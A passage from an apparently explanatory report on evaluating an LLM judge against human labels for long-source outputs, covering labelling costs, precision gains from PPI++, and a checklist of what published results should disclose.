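|---|---|---|
| Reading | 15 hours | 150 hours |
| Guidelines and practice | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Labelling | 33 hours | 33 hours |
| Discussing disagreements | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Total at $14 an hour | $800 | $2,690 |
| Total at $50 an hour | $2,870 | $9,620 |
| One run of the judge, with caching | $9 | $91 |

Five more runs to tune the prompt on one source would add only $46. A third annotator, which the replacement tests require, would add about 24 hours for one source.

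With one source, the team has a human label for every verdict and no longer needs the judge's verdicts on that source. The labels are useful only for testing whether the judge can be trusted on later sources, and one source is weak evidence of that. Ten sources give a much better test but cost more than three times as much. The cheapest way to reduce the cost is to find people who already know the documents, such as the lawyers who worked on a case. The team could also save money by having the second person label only a quarter of the items, which is enough for a rough measure of agreement but leaves more mistakes in the labels.

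The judge makes the estimate of the average only modestly more precise. In the earlier table, 200 labels with PPI++ give as precise an estimate as about 300 labels without a judge. The judge costs $91, while labelling another 100 outputs twice would cost about $240 at the lower wage and $860 at the higher one, not counting any extra reading. The judge saves much more if the team needs a verdict on every output, because two people would need over 330 hours to label all 2,000.

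### What a published result should disclose

Fiedler and Yang and colleagues both give lists of what to report. Combined and adapted to long sources, they come to this:

- the exact judge model, its settings, the full prompt and the date of the run
- the lengths of the sources and outputs, and whether the judge saw the whole source
- how many verdicts the script could read, and how it treated ties and unreadable ones
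- how the team chose the labelled items, who labelled them and how well the annotators agreed before any discussion
- sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals and the number of flawed and sound outputs behind them
- whether the pass rate is raw or corrected, by which method, and whether the systems share error rates
- what the intervals allow for, such as the choice of sources, the size of the labelled sample or variation between runs
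- for comparisons of outputs, the results of swapping their order and padding them
- for panels, the correlation between the judges' errors as well as the number of judges

Yang and colleagues also recommend keeping the raw responses. If the error rates are poor or differ between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the method that gives the most favourable result.
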